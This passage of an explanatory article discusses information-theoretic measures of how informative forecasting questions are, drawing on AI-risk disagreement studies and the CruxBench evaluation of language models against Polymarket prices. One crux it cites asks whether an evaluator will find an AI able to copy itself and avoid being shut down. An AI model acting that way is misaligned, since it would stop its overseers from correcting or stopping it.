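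Each score is a percentage of the maximum possible score, which is the forecaster's initial entropy. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, averaged 6.3%, and the best platform question averaged 0.28%. The superforecasters gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%. The entropy at that probability is 0.025 bits, so 6.3% of it is only 0.0016 bits.

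The scores also depend heavily on who is answering. For a separate group of experts, who gave extinction an average probability of 17%, the most informative question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no highly capable AI system that met a set of criteria for being safely aligned with human intentions. Answering it would remove nearly 15% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.37% of the superforecasters'. The difference comes from the groups' disagreement about what such a system would show, not from an error in the calculation.

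The groups were also too small for precise rankings. McCaslin and colleagues note that a single enthusiastic forecaster could move a question to the top of the ranking, and the Forecasting Research Institute warned in a reply to a reader that only four to six experts had forecast each question. The study measured only how much people expected an answer to change their minds. The researchers suggest checking, once the 2030 questions are settled, whether people update as they expected.

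In another project by the institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. For eight weeks in 2023, the two sides looked for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their minds about an AI catastrophe by 2100. For at least half of the people in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical participants:

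| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability that the crux happens | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.042 | 0.0075 |
| Share of what the oracle would tell | 5% | 9% |

The last two rows are calculated from the other four. The last row is the share of uncertainty removed, since an oracle would remove all of it. The sceptic expects a larger share than the concerned participant does, but less than a fifth as many bits.

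A footnote in *Conditional Trees* mistakenly equates the divergence caused by a "yes" with the drop in entropy it causes. The two are equal only on average over both answers. For the sceptic, if the crux happens, the divergence is 0.025 bits but the entropy rises by 0.132 bits. The mistake doesn't affect the scores, because McCaslin and colleagues averaged divergences.

Rosenberg and colleagues separately measure how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between the two groups, which they call the value of discrimination. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5%. A question can be informative without bringing people together, because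 two people who interpret the same answer in opposite ways can both learn a lot from it and end up further apart.

Each group also considered it highly informative to know whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a shift among people whose judgement you trust would mean that they had seen surprising evidence. Learning of the shift can therefore be useful even when you can't say in advance what the evidence will be.

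### Market prices and CruxBench

Forecasters' judgements are slow and expensive to collect. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on world events, to test how well language models find informative questions. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens trades at 24 cents, the price implies that traders give the event a probability of about 24%.

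One of the 293 questions was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Each of eight models received up to ten news articles and proposed a crux that could be settled within 30 days. Another AI model then looked up the crux's answer and when it became known. Dai and colleagues compared the average price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after.

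They define the value of a crux as its mutual information with the main question. To calculate this for a single crux, we would need the probability of a "yes" and the price that would follow each answer, but we can observe the price after only one answer. For example, after the French police arrested two suspects, nobody could observe what the price would have been if they had arrested no one. We therefore can't calculate the mutual information from a single price change.

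The entropy drop and the divergence are both unbiased estimators of a crux's mutual information, meaning that each averages to it over the possible answers. If the answers that occur are a fair sample of those that could have occurred, the average of either quantity over enough cruxes approaches the average mutual information.

For a single price change, the divergence and the entropy drop still differ. The difference averages to zero, but it can outweigh everything else in a modest sample. Suppose a price of 10% is equally likely to move to 7% or 13%. The mutual information is 0.0073 bits. The divergence is 0.0080 for the fall and 0.0067 for the rise, so either one is a good estimate. The entropy drop is 0.103 for the fall and −0.088 for the rise. With 293 such cruxes, the average entropy drop would typically be wrong by about 0.006 bits, almost as much as the mutual information itself.

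Real price changes vary far more from crux to crux, so the divergence's advantage is smaller in practice. In simulations by Dai and colleagues, the divergence had lower variance than the entropy drop in 78 of 121 settings, mostly those where cruxes were weakly informative. They chose the divergence as their main measure and also report the entropy drop.

| | Average divergence (bits) | Average entropy drop (bits) |
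|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Hindsight | 0.129 | 0.199 |

"Random timing" is the average over all the moments in the 30 days, and "hindsight" is the best moment, which nobody could reliably have picked in advance. Measured by the divergence, only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 did significantly better than random timing. Measured by the entropy drop, none of the models did, and GPT-5.4 ranks sixth instead of third, while GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks fourth instead of last. The divergence ranking is more believable because it has a correlation of 0.90 with an independent index of the models'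 general ability and is less affected by chance.

However, noise inflates the average divergence. If a price wavers between 9% and 11% without any news, every move adds a positive amount to the average divergence, while the entropy drops cancel out over time. The fair baseline for a model's score is therefore the score from random timing, not zero. Against that baseline, the best model's cruxes have an advantage of 0.009 bits.

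Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes improve forecasts by giving three other language models the answer to each crux and asking them to predict the main question. Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes reduced the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.198 to 0.176. Models with higher divergence scores generally produced more helpful cruxes, but GPT-5.4's helped only slightly. Many of its high-scoring cruxes were about public statements rather than actions, and statements can move a market without providing much evidence about the outcome.

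The method assumes that prices are good estimates of probability, that the price after an answer on average equals the price before it, and that there are enough independent questions for chance differences to even out. Dai and colleagues checked the second assumption on 2,088 price changes, and in every price range the average prices before and after were within one percentage point of each other.

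The hardest assumption to defend is that the answer to the crux caused the price change around it. Other news may arrive in the same two days, and traders may have anticipated the answer. In the Louvre case, the cruxes from five models were whether the police would arrest or charge a suspect, or something similar, and each scored 0.135 bits when the arrests raised the price from about 24% to 43%. DeepSeek V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and the crux scored 0.002 bits. The two questions were probably about equally informative on the day the models proposed them, but the score measures only what an answer adds to what traders already know when it arrives, which is closer to conditional mutual information.

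The same problem affects the 64% of cruxes whose answer was "no" because nothing had happened by the deadline. This evidence accumulates over the whole month, and the 48 hours around the deadline capture little of it. The scores therefore probably understate how informative these cruxes are.

We could try to avoid prices by comparing the cruxes' answers with the final outcomes. Across all eight models, the answer was "yes" for 32.4% of the 604 cruxes whose main question ended in "yes", and for 29.5% of the 1,548 others. These frequencies give a mutual information of 0.0006 bits, while the bias formula gives about 0.0003 bits for a sample of this size even if there is no connection. But the frequencies combine cruxes where a "yes" makes the main event more likely with cruxes where it makes the event less likely, so their effects partly cancel.

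Since Dai and colleagues ran their tests, the companies behind the three leading models have released stronger ones, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do. Rerunning the test on the same questions wouldn't show this either, because the newer models' training data may cover the events they would have to predict, so a fair test would need questions that are still open.
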